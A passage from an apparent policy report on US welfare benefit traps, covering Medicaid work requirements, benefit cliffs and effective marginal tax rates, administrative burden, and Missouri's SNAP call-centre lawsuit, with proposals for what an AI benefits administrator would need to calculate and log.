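- The person meets the work requirement or becomes exempt, and can get Medicaid itself.
- The person would no longer qualify for Medicaid anyway, for example because of higher income. Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the income limit as 138 percent of the poverty line, or $22,025 a year for one person in 2026.

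Suppose Daniel earned $17,000 before he lost his job. In August he has no earnings, so he would qualify for Medicaid if not for the work requirement. His income for the year is high enough for a subsidy, but he is barred from getting one. If he starts a job in September at $900 a month, he meets the requirement that month, but a September application depends on whether he met it in August. He can get Medicaid in October at the earliest, and the bar on subsidies still applies in September. If the job pays $2,000 a month, he is over the Medicaid limit and the bar ends at once. He can then get a subsidy if the marketplace lets him enrol at that time of year and his employer offers no suitable insurance.

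KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* reports that the Congressional Budget Office, analysing the House version of the bill, expected nobody disenrolled under the requirement to be eligible for the credit. The bar itself probably changes the outcome for far fewer people than this estimate suggests. The credit normally starts at the poverty line, about $15,960 a year for one person, and the 2025 law also ended an exception for some immigrants below it, as CMS's *Working Families Tax Cuts Act (WFTCA), Section 71302* (2025) explains, so people below the line would get no credit with or without the bar. Someone at the poverty line earns an average of $1,330 a month, more than twice the $580 that satisfies the work requirement.

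The bar therefore mainly affects people with uneven incomes, like Daniel, and people who complied but could not prove it. The statute requires people to "demonstrate" work, so missing proof appears to trigger the bar as well. If Ruth Keller, the cleaner whose employer closed, earned more than the poverty line over the year, she could lose both Medicaid and the subsidy because of the same missing letter.

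### How rare a return must be

Under the federal rules, a refusal over work hours is never an absorbing state, because CMS bars states from imposing a waiting period or a lock-out, so a person can reapply the next day. Whether it is near-absorbing depends on how many people regain coverage and how soon.

If a lapsed person returns with probability $r$ each month and stays lapsed with probability $s$, the chance of being back within $n$ months is

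$$r + rs + rs^2 + \dots + rs^{n-1}$$

The table applies this to both versions of the monthly example and to a third programme, which has a long waiting list that nobody leaves before reaching the front.

| Monthly chances after a lapse | Back within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 12 months | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return 0.30, give up 0.10 | 30% | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Return 0.10, give up 0.10 | 10% | 24% | 47% | 50% |
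| Return 0.02, nobody gives up | 2% | 6% | 22% | 100% |

The last column would be a poor basis for deciding which rules trap people. Everyone in the third programme returns eventually, but the average wait is 50 months, and a patient who needs insulin cannot go four years without coverage. A workable definition of a trap needs a deadline and a minimum chance of returning before it.

For an individual case, the deadline should depend on what the person stands to lose. Keller's tablets run out in May, so a route that gets her back in June is too slow, even if it is certain. To review a whole programme, an agency needs one deadline for everybody so that it can compare this year's rules with last year's. It might review any situation from which fewer than half of eligible people return within three months, which would flag the second and third programmes but not the first. Both numbers are policy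 choices. A stricter threshold would catch more people who are waiting when a phone call could help them, but it would also send officials many cases that would have resolved themselves.

Case records can support a finding that a situation is near-absorbing, but only the rules can show that it is absorbing, with no way back. If an agency follows 20 people for a year and none returns, the true yearly chance of return could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. Relying on the rules alone can also lead to mistakes, because they don't show how many people take a route that is open. An AI administrator needs both kinds of evidence, whether people supply the probabilities or the system learns to recognise dead ends from experience.

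### People who differ and people who stop trying

The monthly example gives every lapsed person the same 0.30 chance of returning. Suppose instead that half of those who lapse have a 0.55 chance, perhaps because they have steady jobs and payslips, and the other half have a 0.05 chance. Everyone still has a 0.10 chance of giving up. The expected time from a lapse to giving up is 120 months for the first group and 20 for the second. The average is still 70, so an agency that checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

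The mixture also changes over time. People with good chances leave the lapsed group quickly, and by the second month about 71 percent of those remaining have poor chances. The group's return rate drops from 30 percent to about 20 percent, although no individual's chance has changed. An official might conclude from this drop that people were becoming discouraged.

After a refusal, a claimant may stop believing that another application is worth the effort, which breaks the model's assumption that only the present situation matters. Suppose the chance of return is 0.30 after a first lapse and 0.10 after every later one. The expected time from first enrolment to giving up is then 60 months instead of 90. The model can account for this if "lapsed" is split into "lapsed for the first time" and "lapsed again", but each split leaves fewer cases for estimating each probability.

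Records of repeated lapses can help tell the two explanations apart. If people differ in how easily they return, those who lapse a second time are mostly people who returned easily the first time, and in the mixed example their first-month return rate rises to about 41 percent. If refusals discourage people, the rate falls. An agency that finds a rise should look for the people who never returned after their first lapse. If it finds a fall, preventing the first wrongful closure is worth more than the months of coverage it saves, because it also protects the person's willingness to apply again.

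## Benefit cliffs

A claimant can lose benefits by earning more as well as by working too little. As pay rises, taxes go up and most income-tested benefits go down. The effective marginal tax rate is the share of extra earnings lost to both changes. At a rate of 30 percent, a worker keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar. Above 100 percent, a raise leaves her with less money than before. This is called a benefit cliff.

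*Effective Marginal Tax Rates/Benefit Cliffs*, from ASPE, the research and planning office of the US health department, uses "cliff" only for a benefit loss at least as large as the raise. People often use the word for any steep effective marginal tax rate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, for example, associates cliffs with rates of 17 to 65 percent. A worker who faces a rate of 65 percent still keeps 35 percent of a raise, so that rate is a steep phase-out rather than a cliff.

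### A raise that leaves a family poorer

Suppose a single mother's earnings rise by $3,000 a year. Her taxes go up by $400 and her food aid falls by $700. The raise also takes her over the income limit for childcare support, which was worth $4,000. She loses $5,100 in all, so the family is $2,100 worse off. Her effective marginal tax rate is 5,100 divided by 3,000, or 170 percent.

If $E$ stands for earnings and $N$ for what the family has after taxes and benefits, the rate is

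$$1 - \frac{\text{change in } N}{\text{change in } E} = 1 - \frac{-2{,}100}{3{,}000} = 1.7$$

Higher taxes and reduced food aid alone would have taken about 37 percent of the raise and left her $1,900 better off. The childcare support creates the cliff because it stops all at once.

SNAP, the food assistance programme, combines both designs. Benefits fall by 24 to 36 cents for each extra dollar earned, but under the standard federal rules they end completely when income passes 130 percent of the poverty line. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) gives the example of a family of four that earns $41,500 and receives $3,600 in SNAP. A $700 raise takes the family over the limit and leaves it $2,900 poorer. Most states soften this cliff with an option called broad-based categorical eligibility, which lets them raise the limit to as much as 200 percent of the poverty line. Under a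 high enough limit, the same raise would cost the family about $170 to $250 in SNAP, and it would keep the rest before taxes.

### How software finds a cliff

A program can find cliffs by calculating a family's net resources at many earnings levels. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) defines net resources as income plus benefits, minus taxes and expenses. The search has four steps.

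1. Record the family's location, children's ages, expenses and current benefits.
2. Calculate its net resources at its present earnings.
3. Raise earnings by a small amount, apply every tax and benefit rule again, and recalculate.
4. Repeat step 3 until the family is better off than it is now.

If the first increase in earnings makes the family worse off, the loss zone runs from its present earnings to the level at which it is as well off as before. The program repeats the search from each higher level of earnings to find cliffs further up.

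The table applies this to the mother in the example, assuming that she is exactly at the income limit for childcare support, so any raise ends it, and that taxes and reductions in food aid still take the same 37 percent.

| Raise | Change in net resources | Effective marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$3,367 | 437% |
| $3,000 | −$2,100 | 170% |
| $6,000 | −$200 | 103% |
| $7,000 | +$433 | 94% |
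| $10,000 | +$2,333 | 77% |

She needs a raise of about $6,320 to get back to where she started. A program that tested earnings only every $10,000 would miss the cliff. The rate is also an awkward measure for giving advice, because one childcare limit in the table produces rates from 77 to 437 percent, depending on the size of the raise. But she can compare the width of the loss zone directly with the jobs on offer.

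Annual totals can miss cash shortages during the year. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality notes that families often lose monthly help before tax credits make up the difference, so a family could come out ahead over the year and still be unable to pay the rent in March. Health coverage is also hard to convert into dollars, because it is worth far more to someone who needs cancer treatment than to someone who rarely sees a doctor.

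Net resources can also depend on the family's history, because some programmes, like Medicaid with its look-back, apply different rules to new applicants and people already enrolled. Well-designed software would therefore calculate net resources under both sets of rules at each earnings level. The difference between the two results is what a worker would lose if she left a benefit and then returned to it at her old pay.

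### Calculators and policy data

The Atlanta Fed maintains a Policy Rules Database, with a public dashboard for exploring benefit cliffs in different places. It also offers a free set of calculators called CLIFF. Five states have adopted its tools. Florida passed a law in 2024 that makes a cliff calculator part of job counselling sessions, and South Carolina passed a similar one in 2023. Alabama's version, DAVID, is for case managers and career coaches. Louisiana has adopted a calculator, and Tennessee planned to have one in all its American Job Centers by the end of 2026.

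ASPE published its own calculator in 2023, with a demonstration version and open-source code. It estimates how a change in earnings would affect a person's net income and effective marginal tax rate. The calculators apply written rules to facts the user enters, so they don't require machine learning.

States use these tools mainly to advise workers and job seekers. An AI administrator could run the same calculation when a claimant reports a job offer, and warn her before she accepts it. This is only a proposal, and it would need detailed facts about each household. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Understanding benefit cliffs and marginal tax rates* notes that people with similar earnings can face very different rates.

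### How many people face high rates

Researchers estimate how common high rates are by applying the tax and benefit rules to a sample of households before and after a hypothetical raise. In ASPE's 2019 simulations, households with children just above the poverty line had a median rate of 51 percent. Among households that received childcare subsidies, only 3 percent would lose the whole subsidy after a $2,000 raise. About 7 percent of households on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gives cash to poor families with children, faced a rate of 70 percent or more. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argued in an older commentary that rates for low-income people vary widely but are most often low or moderate.

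Examples built around one family can look much worse. Washington University in St. Louis' *Public benefits ‘cliffs’ can trap low-wage workers, study finds* describes a single mother of two whose earnings could rise from $34,000 to $80,000 without any financial gain. Within that range, a raise from $31 to $33 an hour would add $4,160 to her pay but cost her nearly $15,000 in childcare support. The National Center for Children in Poverty's *Improving Family Economic Security* (2025) simulates a two-parent family in Alabama whose net resources stagnate while its earnings rise by more than $40,000. The Atlanta Fed calls this a plateau, because lost benefits cancel most of the extra pay but don't make the family poorer.

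The simulations and the examples are compatible. ASPE's 3 percent is the share of families that one modest raise would now push over the childcare limit. Over ten years of rising pay, many more would reach it. The examples also assume that a family receives several benefits, and a family with only one will meet fewer cliffs.

### Workers who hold back

The best survey evidence comes from *The Impact of Benefits Cliffs and Asset Limits on Low-Wage Workers* (Roll, Miller and Despard, 2025), which in late 2023 surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,511 US workers with incomes below 250 percent of the poverty line. Of the 1,174 in at least one public programme, 21.8 percent said they had done something to stay eligible. Washington University in St. Louis estimates that roughly 4 million workers nationwide have done so. The most common step was refusing extra hours, at 11.1 percent,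 while 8.4 percent had declined a raise or promotion and 8.3 percent a job offer.

In *Understanding Economic Risk for Low-Income Families*, a report for the US health department, Spitzer, Chandler and colleagues (2024) found a higher figure, with 39 percent of respondents saying they had at some time made a life decision to keep benefits. Their survey included former as well as current recipients, and about a third of the sample came from panels that people had volunteered to join. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of why they acted, and neither shows that the people who acted to keep benefits were near a cliff. Roll and colleagues note that confusing rules can make workers fear a cliff even when they are far from one.

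Fear of losing the new job is part of the explanation, since a small raise that may last only a few months is a poor exchange for a dependable benefit. ASPE (2021) reported on nine focus groups held in 2019 with 44 working parents who received benefits. Many expected employment to be unstable, and they raised this repeatedly although the discussion questions did not mention job security.

### An experiment with job offers

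Spitzer and colleagues tested this reasoning with a discrete-choice experiment, in which researchers vary the details of invented situations and ask people to choose between options. In early 2024, 1,804 current and former benefit recipients each read up to five short stories. In one, Angel earns $2,100 a month at a landscaping company and could earn $300 more at a golf course, but would lose $100 a month in SNAP. Respondents said whether Angel should take the job.

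The stories varied in how secure the new job was, how much the worker would gain and lose, and whether benefits would stop. When benefits did stop, a worker who later lost the job would either get them back automatically or have to reapply. Respondents recommended 85 percent of the jobs when no benefit was at risk, 76 percent when benefits would return automatically, and 67 percent when the worker would have to reapply. Automatic return therefore removed about half the deterrent effect of losing benefits.

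The table gives the share of respondents who recommended each job when benefits would stop.

| Change in monthly pay and benefits | Effective marginal tax rate | Unstable job, must reapply | Unstable job, automatic return | Stable job, must reapply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$750, −$250 | 33% | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| +$300, −$100 | 33% | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| +$650, −$450 | 69% | 45% | 58% | 71% |

None of these offers involves a true cliff, because the worker gains at least $200 a month in every one. Yet most respondents advised against the unstable job with the 69 percent rate if the worker would have to reapply. The rate also seemed to matter. Among offers that added $200, respondents recommended 70 percent at the lower rate and 64 percent at the higher one, averaged over the job and benefit conditions. But the higher rate also came with the largest benefit loss, so respondents may simply have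 disliked losing $450.

Advising a fictional person is easier than deciding for oneself, and Spitzer and colleagues trust the differences between conditions more than the percentages. Automatic return was also hypothetical, since few programmes offer it.

Parents with childcare subsidies were the most sensitive to losing them. The share recommending the job fell by 26 percentage points if they would have to reapply, compared with 13 points for TANF recipients. But in the survey by Roll and colleagues, only 4.8 percent of workers with childcare assistance had acted to keep it, the lowest share for any of 11 programmes. Both results could be true if few parents get close enough to the eligibility limit to face the choice, as ASPE's simulations suggest. Some of the survey's programme groups were also very small.

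### Studies of actual earnings

If many workers held their pay down to keep a benefit, payroll records should show an unusual number of people earning just under the point where the benefit begins to fall, a pattern economists call bunching. Bitler, Cook and Rothbaum (2021), in *Working for Your Bread*, looked for bunching among SNAP recipients in administrative data. Cook concluded, according to Tufts University (2024), that work decisions are "largely not distorted" at the point where SNAP starts to fall.

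That point is a kink, not a cliff. Before taxes, a worker who crosses it still keeps most of each extra dollar, so she has little reason to stop there. The finding is good evidence that a gradual phase-out of 24 to 36 percent does little to discourage work, but much weaker evidence of how a parent would respond to the prospect of losing $15,000 in childcare.

Cook and East (2023), in *The Effect of Means-Tested Transfers on Work*, studied whether receiving SNAP changes how much people work. They used the nearly random assignment of applicants to caseworkers, which made otherwise similar people more or less likely to receive the benefit. Across all working-age applicants, they found no effect on work. This result also provides little evidence about cliffs, since it compares getting SNAP with not getting it.

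Small average effects are consistent with the survey answers. If 11 percent of workers each gave up a tenth of their hours, average hours would fall by only about 1 percent, which many studies would miss. Some recipients also have little ability to change how much they work. In 2024 Senate testimony, Wilschke said that most people on disability benefits cannot realistically be expected to return to work, and doubted that the payments were large enough to discourage much work. Workers do respond in some settings, though. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on tax credits in which reported earnings cluster near the level that brings the largest refund, especially among the self-employed.

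Gradual phase-outs probably change total work very little, though a minority of workers do seem to turn down hours or jobs to protect a benefit. How much pay they lose at true cliffs is uncertain. Measuring it would require earnings records for people just below a large cliff, matched with records of their benefits.

### Policies and pilots that soften cliffs

States can ignore some earnings when they decide eligibility. Indiana exempts up to $15,000 in increased earnings for families already on TANF, and Maine ignores all pay from the first three months of a job that someone starts while on the programme. Florida's School Readiness Plus extends childcare help to families above the usual limit and asks them to pay more as their income rises. These changes cost money. A slower phase-out also extends benefits to people with higher incomes, who then keep less of each raise.

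Other projects replace part of the lost benefit with cash. In Onondaga County, New York, people leaving TANF receive their full former benefit for a year and half of it for another year. Pilot projects in the Seattle area paid participants in job programmes $500 to $1,000 a month. Ohio's Benefits Bridge offers up to $8,000 for reaching set goals.

There is little evidence yet on whether such projects raise earnings in the long run. The Atlanta Fed calls Seattle's results promising but gives no figures for them. American Institutes for Research's *Mapping State Policy Strategies to Address Benefits Cliffs* (2026) describes plans to add evidence on effectiveness to an online guide that covered 12 states' policies. Temporary payments can also postpone a cliff without removing it. If a parent in Onondaga County is still in the loss zone after two years, the family becomes poorer when the money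 stops. An evaluation that ended while participants were still receiving payments would not measure that loss.

### Limits on savings

An asset limit caps what a person may own and still qualify for a benefit. People on Supplemental Security Income (SSI) can lose eligibility if they have more than $2,000 in savings, or $3,000 for a couple. A $20 gift could therefore put a recipient with $1,990 in the bank over the limit. Roll and colleagues found that 9.1 percent of workers in public programmes had kept their savings below a limit.

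Savings would help people get past an earnings cliff. If a worker takes an insecure job and it ends, she needs money to live on until her benefits resume, but a low asset limit stops her from saving that money while she is on the benefit. She would have to leave the benefit before she could save enough to leave it safely. This closely resembles a circular requirement, although no office demands the savings and a relative's help could get her out of it.

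Colorado has abolished its asset limit for TANF, and only a handful of states still have one for SNAP. But people may keep obeying a limit after it is abolished. Roll and colleagues cite earlier research in which TANF recipients often believed the limits were much stricter than they were. An agency that abolishes a limit therefore needs to tell current recipients clearly that they may save.

### When a cliff becomes a trap

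A cliff gives a worker a reason to refuse a raise, but it does not always trap her. The family in the SNAP example is back where it started, before taxes, once its earnings rise by $3,600, and one promotion might provide that. The mother in St. Louis would have to more than double her pay before she gained anything. If no employer will offer her that much, she cannot cross the loss zone in one step. She could cross it in stages, but she would spend years taking on more work for no more money, and losing childcare would make her poorer along the way.

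Not every plateau should be called a trap, since she is no worse off if she stays where she is, and benefits for poor families must end somewhere. But if every better job within her reach would leave her family poorer, she can't afford to accept the higher pay that employers would offer her.

A benefit that is hard to regain can trap someone even without a cliff. Suppose a worker accepts the experiment's offer of $650 more a month and loses a $450 benefit, leaving her $200 a month better off. After six months the job ends and she returns to her old pay, having gained $1,200. If the agency takes three months to restore her benefit, she loses $1,350 and would have done better to refuse the job. If it takes two months, she is still $300 ahead. A worker can therefore be right to be cautious about an insecure job even when her effective marginal tax rate is well below 100 percent.

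An AI administrator could test for both problems. It would first compare the loss zone with the claimant's actual job offers, and existing calculators could do most of this. It would then estimate what she would lose if the job ended early, using a model of lapses and returns to work out her chance of regaining the benefit each month.

The calculation has to cover the whole household, because work that helps one person keep a benefit may reduce another person's. Celeste Thompson, a caregiver in Montana, told the Daily Montanan (2026) that she had to leave Medicaid because of the work requirement. Working more would have helped her comply, but her earnings count towards her husband's disability assistance, so he could have lost it. Earning $580 a month also satisfies the federal requirement, so an adviser would need to check whether she could earn that much without ending his assistance.

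### A cancer survivor in Montana

*A Cancer Survivor Hoped To Work* (Houghton, 2026) describes how merely hoping to work put Taya Hailstone's coverage at risk. Hailstone is 19 and has been in remission from childhood Hodgkin lymphoma for five years, but the cancer permanently damaged her organs and nerves. She stopped receiving Social Security disability payments because she hoped to get well enough to work and to save more than the programme allowed. Her health still varies from day to day, and she says she is too sick to work consistently.

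After Montana officials learned that the payments had stopped, the state decided in 2025 that she no longer qualified for Medicaid on the basis of disability. It moved her to the Children's Health Insurance Program three months before she became too old for it. The state had not asked her doctors for records, according to letters that KFF Health News reviewed. She has kept Medicaid while she appeals, and says she could not afford her treatment without it. The state does not comment on individual cases.

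Hailstone lost her coverage because the end of a benefit under one programme led officials to reconsider her eligibility for another. This was not a benefit cliff in the strict sense, since no raise triggered the loss, and a calculator that varied only her earnings would have missed the risk. Whether she is trapped depends on her medical condition and on the appeal. If she still meets the disability standard, she qualifies for the coverage and can seek to regain it through the appeal.

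An AI administrator would need that link in its rules to warn someone like her before she gave up the payments. It would also need to record why payments stopped, because people who leave disability benefits after recovering can look identical in a payment database to those who leave hoping to recover. Their treating doctors' records would help tell them apart.

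## Administrative burden and exits that fail in practice

Many people lose benefits even though the rules give them a way to keep them. They miss a letter, cannot get through on the phone or give up partway. Researchers call the costs of dealing with an agency administrative burden, and Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, describe three kinds:

- Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists and what it requires.
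- Compliance costs are the time and effort that go into paperwork, documents and appointments.
- Psychological costs are the stress and other emotional effects of dealing with officials.

LaDiamond Lopez, a mother of two in Phoenix, bore all three. According to Fortune (2026), she lost her SNAP benefits in January because officials wanted more proof of her income and household. She had former employers sign forms confirming that she no longer worked for them, and she added her children to her lease. The state approved her at the end of May, then asked for more documents. "It's a panic," she said.

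Administrative burden stops some people at each step, whereas a circular requirement stops everyone who starts without the documents. If a renewal has five steps and 90 percent of the people who reach each step complete it, only about 59 percent will finish. The procedure for tracing documents would miss this problem, because the rules allow everyone to renew.

Roll, Despard and Chun (2025), in *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid*, measured how common these burdens are, using the survey of low-wage workers that also asked about benefit cliffs. People who had received, applied for or considered SNAP or Medicaid in the past year answered questions about seven difficulties. The shares reporting each difficulty ranged from 9 percent, for unfair treatment because of race or ethnicity, to 32 percent, for trouble working out whether they were eligible. Trouble with documents,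 trouble attending meetings or reaching offices, disrespectful staff and feelings of powerlessness each affected 20 to 26 percent of respondents for SNAP and 14 to 20 percent for Medicaid. Rates may differ among people too ill to work, whom a survey of workers largely misses.

### Medicaid renewals after the pandemic

From March 2020, states that accepted extra federal money generally could not remove people from Medicaid. This protection ended on March 31, 2023, and states spent the next year or more rechecking everyone's eligibility. *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements*, a review of the evidence by McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues (2026), reports that states disenrolled 25 million people, about seven in ten for procedural reasons.

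Some of those roughly 17 million people were not trapped, because they had found other insurance or knew they no longer qualified, and ignored the form. But new applications rose more in states with high rates of procedural termination, which suggests that many people still qualified and had to reapply. State practice also mattered a great deal. In the first year, Maine ended coverage for 8.3 percent of the people enrolled in March 2023, and Oklahoma for more than 50 percent, though some of that gap may reflect how quickly each state worked through its caseload.

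The best evidence that eligible people receive procedural denials comes from a project to improve automatic renewals, in which a state confirms eligibility from data it already has. CMS and the United States Digital Service, a federal technology team, helped several states apply their existing rules and data sources more effectively. In those states, automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points relative to other states, all renewals rose by 7.7 points, and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points.

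If these rates all count everyone due for renewal, about a third of the extra automatic renewals went to people who would otherwise have lost coverage, and the rest went to people who would have returned the form anyway. A state can renew someone automatically only if its data show that the person qualifies, so most of the people the project saved from procedural denial were eligible. The participating states may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result, but the change is too large to dismiss easily.

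Work requirements are harder to automate. States had no reason to record whether someone was a student or cared for a disabled relative, because neither fact used to affect Medicaid eligibility. When Arkansas introduced an earlier work requirement and New Hampshire prepared to, the two states could automatically clear half to two-thirds of the people subject to the rule. Most of the rest, at least a sixth of everyone subject to it, lost coverage or would have. In Michigan more than 80,000 people, most of them still eligible, were about to lose coverage when a federal court stopped the policy.

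### Interviews for food assistance

SNAP renewals cannot be fully automatic because recipients must complete an interview. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) summarises three studies of how agencies arrange these interviews. In one, a field experiment in Los Angeles, Giannella and colleagues let applicants call for an interview when it suited them, which raised approvals by 6 percent and long-term participation by 2 percent. In another, in Boulder County, Colorado, Kim and colleagues found that people reminded by text message finished their interviews earlier than people reminded by mail and were 10 percent more likely to complete them.

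Homonoff and Somerville studied the timing of interviews for renewing food benefits. People with later interviews had less time to reschedule a missed one, and fewer of them renewed successfully. Some of those who lost benefits still qualified. The interview date is unrelated to how much a household needs food, so the study is good evidence that a procedure can remove eligible people more or less by chance.

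The effects in Los Angeles and Boulder County are modest and depend on someone answering the phone. Missouri also let applicants choose when to call for an interview, but its results were much worse.

### Missouri's call centre

In February 2022, Missourians who could not complete their SNAP interviews sued the state's Department of Social Services. According to the *Order* of May 9, 2024, in *Holmes v. Knodell*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, a federal waiver exempted the department from scheduling interviews. The department sent each applicant a letter with instructions to call within five days. Its software automatically denied any application without a completed interview after 30 days, however often the applicant had tried.

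In July 2023 callers waited more than 50 minutes on average, and the phone system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the queue. More than half of all denials that month were for missed interviews. The department had 200 to 300 call-centre staff for all tasks. It estimated that it would need about 400 staff working only on interview calls to answer 80 percent of those calls within two minutes.

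The software's rule for turning calls away made the problem worse late in the day. When the queue was full, the software estimated the caller's wait, added two hours and ended the call if the result was later than closing time. With a two-hour wait and a 6 p.m. closing time, it would turn away anyone who called after 2 p.m. Those callers couldn't book an appointment either, because they could do so only after reaching the queue.

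Mary Holmes, who has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease, had no internet access or reliable transport. She paid a relative to drive her to an office in January 2022 and asked for an interview there, but staff told her to wait for a call. Two days later she answered the department's call, but nobody came on the line. She called back the next day, found 472 people ahead of her and waited two hours. The day after that there were 692 people ahead of her, and she waited another hour and 37 minutes. In February the department denied her application because she had not completed the interview.

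Denise Davis, another plaintiff, tried the department's online chat and the phone number for her local office, but both directed her to the call centre. By then, the recorded message for callers who could not join the queue suggested online chat or a visit to an office. These routes referred people to one another without providing an interview.

The way out worked for people who had a lawyer to act for them. The department interviewed and approved Holmes and Davis only after they joined the lawsuit. When their lawyers passed on the names of just over three dozen other people who were having trouble, the department promptly scheduled interviews for those people.

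Judge Douglas Harpool ruled that the department had violated federal SNAP law, the constitutional right to due process and disability law. A year later, he found no progress (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, *Order*, 2025). In March 2025 the interview line turned away 50,488 calls, and 48.22 percent of application rejections were solely for a missed interview. He ordered the department to answer 90 percent of callers within 20 minutes and to limit rejections for missed interviews to 20 percent of all applications.

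Missed interviews accounted for 37 percent of denials by September 2025, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. That figure cannot be compared directly with the judge's target, which is a share of all applications. If a state denies half its applications, for example, 37 percent of denials is 18.5 percent of applications, which would meet the target.

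Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reports that Missouri appealed, arguing that the plaintiffs had no right to sue because they already had their benefits, and that the judge had ordered far more than they needed. One appeals judge asked whether the same problems might return when the plaintiffs had to renew their benefits. The state had not disputed that its phone system was overwhelmed. According to NCLEJ's *New Work Requirement Adds Red Tape to Missouri’s Snarled Food Aid System*, the department has also said that temporary workers in other areas freed staff to process SNAP applications, and that it tries several times to reach each applicant.

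### How abandoned calls come back

A SNAP applicant who gives up on a phone queue can't go elsewhere, as a shop's customer might, and usually calls again. Today's unanswered calls therefore add to tomorrow's queue.

A simplified version of the model by Daw and colleagues shows the effect. Suppose 100 new applicants need interviews each day and staff can complete 80. The queue cannot grow forever, so in the long run 20 people a day must give up for good. If only one hang-up in ten is final, it takes 200 hang-ups a day to produce those 20 losses. In general, if $N$ people apply, staff complete $C$ interviews and a share $g$ of hang-ups are final, the number of hang-ups is

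$$H = \frac{N - C}{g}$$

| Interviews completed a day | Share of hang-ups that are final | People who give up for good | Hang-ups | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 in 10 | 20 | 200 | 280 |
| 80 | 1 in 2 | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| 90 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 | 190 |

Persistent callers make the queue much longer and change who loses out, but the number who lose out stays the same. Adding enough capacity to complete 10 more interviews a day halves both the losses and the hang-ups.

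The full model includes people who must call again after sending documents, and people who return every six months to renew. Daw and colleagues fitted it to daily call-centre records that the lawsuit had made public, covering four centres in Missouri. At one centre, they estimated that only 623 of about 2,930 daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits.

An agency that overlooks repeat calls will hire too few people. Erlang-A, the standard staffing formula mentioned in federal guidance, treats anyone who hangs up as gone for good, so each hang-up appears to shorten the queue. The centre had 52 staff, but bringing its average wait below one minute would take 125 according to Erlang-A and 194 according to the new model. The two methods agreed at a centre where callers rarely had to wait.

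The model suggests that the 52-person centre could bring waits below two minutes with no new staff if it shortened calls by 75 percent or if recipients renewed once a year. With 50 more staff, it would need to shorten calls by half. Extra paperwork makes waits longer, because a call that ends with a request for documents often leads to another call. Missouri began asking for more proof on October 1, 2026, and now accepts bills, receipts, leases and bank statements, according to a notice from the Missouri Department of Social Services. Cunningham (2026), in *More Missourians need SNAP benefits*, reports that approvals have fallen although need has grown.

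These estimates are rough because the court records do not identify repeat callers. Daw and colleagues inferred redialling from the plaintiffs' accounts and patterns in daily call volume, then tested a range of assumptions. The model also works with averages, so it cannot estimate one applicant's chance of getting through within 30 days, which an AI administrator would need to know before closing a case.

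Daw and colleagues call the result "emergent arbitrariness", unfairness that comes from how the parts of a system interact. They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, in which Michigan automatically refused people whose names appeared on a list of felony warrants. Michigan could fix that by removing the check. In Missouri, an auditor who opened Holmes's file would find an application, the required notices, a 30-day deadline and no interview. The denial followed the department's procedure exactly. The auditor would see the problem only by comparing the number of people who had to call with the number of calls staff could answer.

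### Nebraska and Michigan

Nebraska began enforcing the Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026. A state spokesperson called the rollout "very successful" and pointed out that 93 percent of existing enrollees had kept their coverage, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Clinics and advocacy groups blamed many problems on poor training and too few staff.

Eli McCreary of Omaha, then 64, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and says he can hardly walk. He says a hospital told him he had lost Medicaid, and a call-centre worker told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests, and had to wait another month to see a cancer doctor.

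Both accounts can be true, because a programme can keep 93 percent of its enrollees and still wrongly remove many of the other 7 percent. At that rate, about 4,900 of the roughly 70,000 Nebraskans subject to the rule would lose coverage. The state's figure does not show how many of those removed were working or too ill to work. To find out, Nebraska would have to check a sample of closed cases against medical and wage records.

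KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* reports that Marie Noon, a former bank manager with a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 to a Michigan Medicaid programme for disabled people who work. The state's eligibility software did not register her disability, so it used the wrong income formula, and the state refused her for earning too much. She says that when she phoned for help, state workers did not know about the programme. She paid hundreds of dollars for medicines and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January.

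Noon's lawyer says the state already had all the information it needed, and that her organisation hears of two or three such denials a month. Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, said it had found no fault that routinely denies coverage to disabled people. The state said it knew of no widespread problem. The complaints don't show how common the error is, especially since some people may give up without complaining, as Noon says she often wanted to.

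Michigan added a check for a related mistake in January 2025, after advocates complained that the software was enrolling disabled people in a plan limited to family planning and sexual health. The state changed the software to evaluate every other kind of coverage first. An AI administrator could likewise evaluate every other kind of coverage before refusing anyone, and look for records that contradict the reason for refusing.

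### What an agent would have to log

Most case files record what a claimant completed. To detect an exit that fails in practice, an AI administrator would also need to record what the claimant tried to do and what happened next.

| What to log | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Calls turned away, time on hold, online chats and office visits | The claimant tried to complete the interview |
| Returned letters and agency calls that never reached a worker | The agency's own attempts failed |
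| Each type of eligibility tested, with the facts used | The agency applied the wrong rules |
| Requests for help or for another format | The claimant cannot use the ordinary route |
| New applications after a closure, and their results | The agency closed the cases of people who still qualified |

Harpool's 2025 order turned some of these records into a test. It barred the department from denying an application for a missed interview if the applicant had made "reasonable attempts". Any of the following was enough:

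- The phone system had turned the applicant away from the interview line more than once.
- The applicant had joined the queue twice and waited more than 15 minutes each time.
- Staff had logged the applicant's visit to an office.
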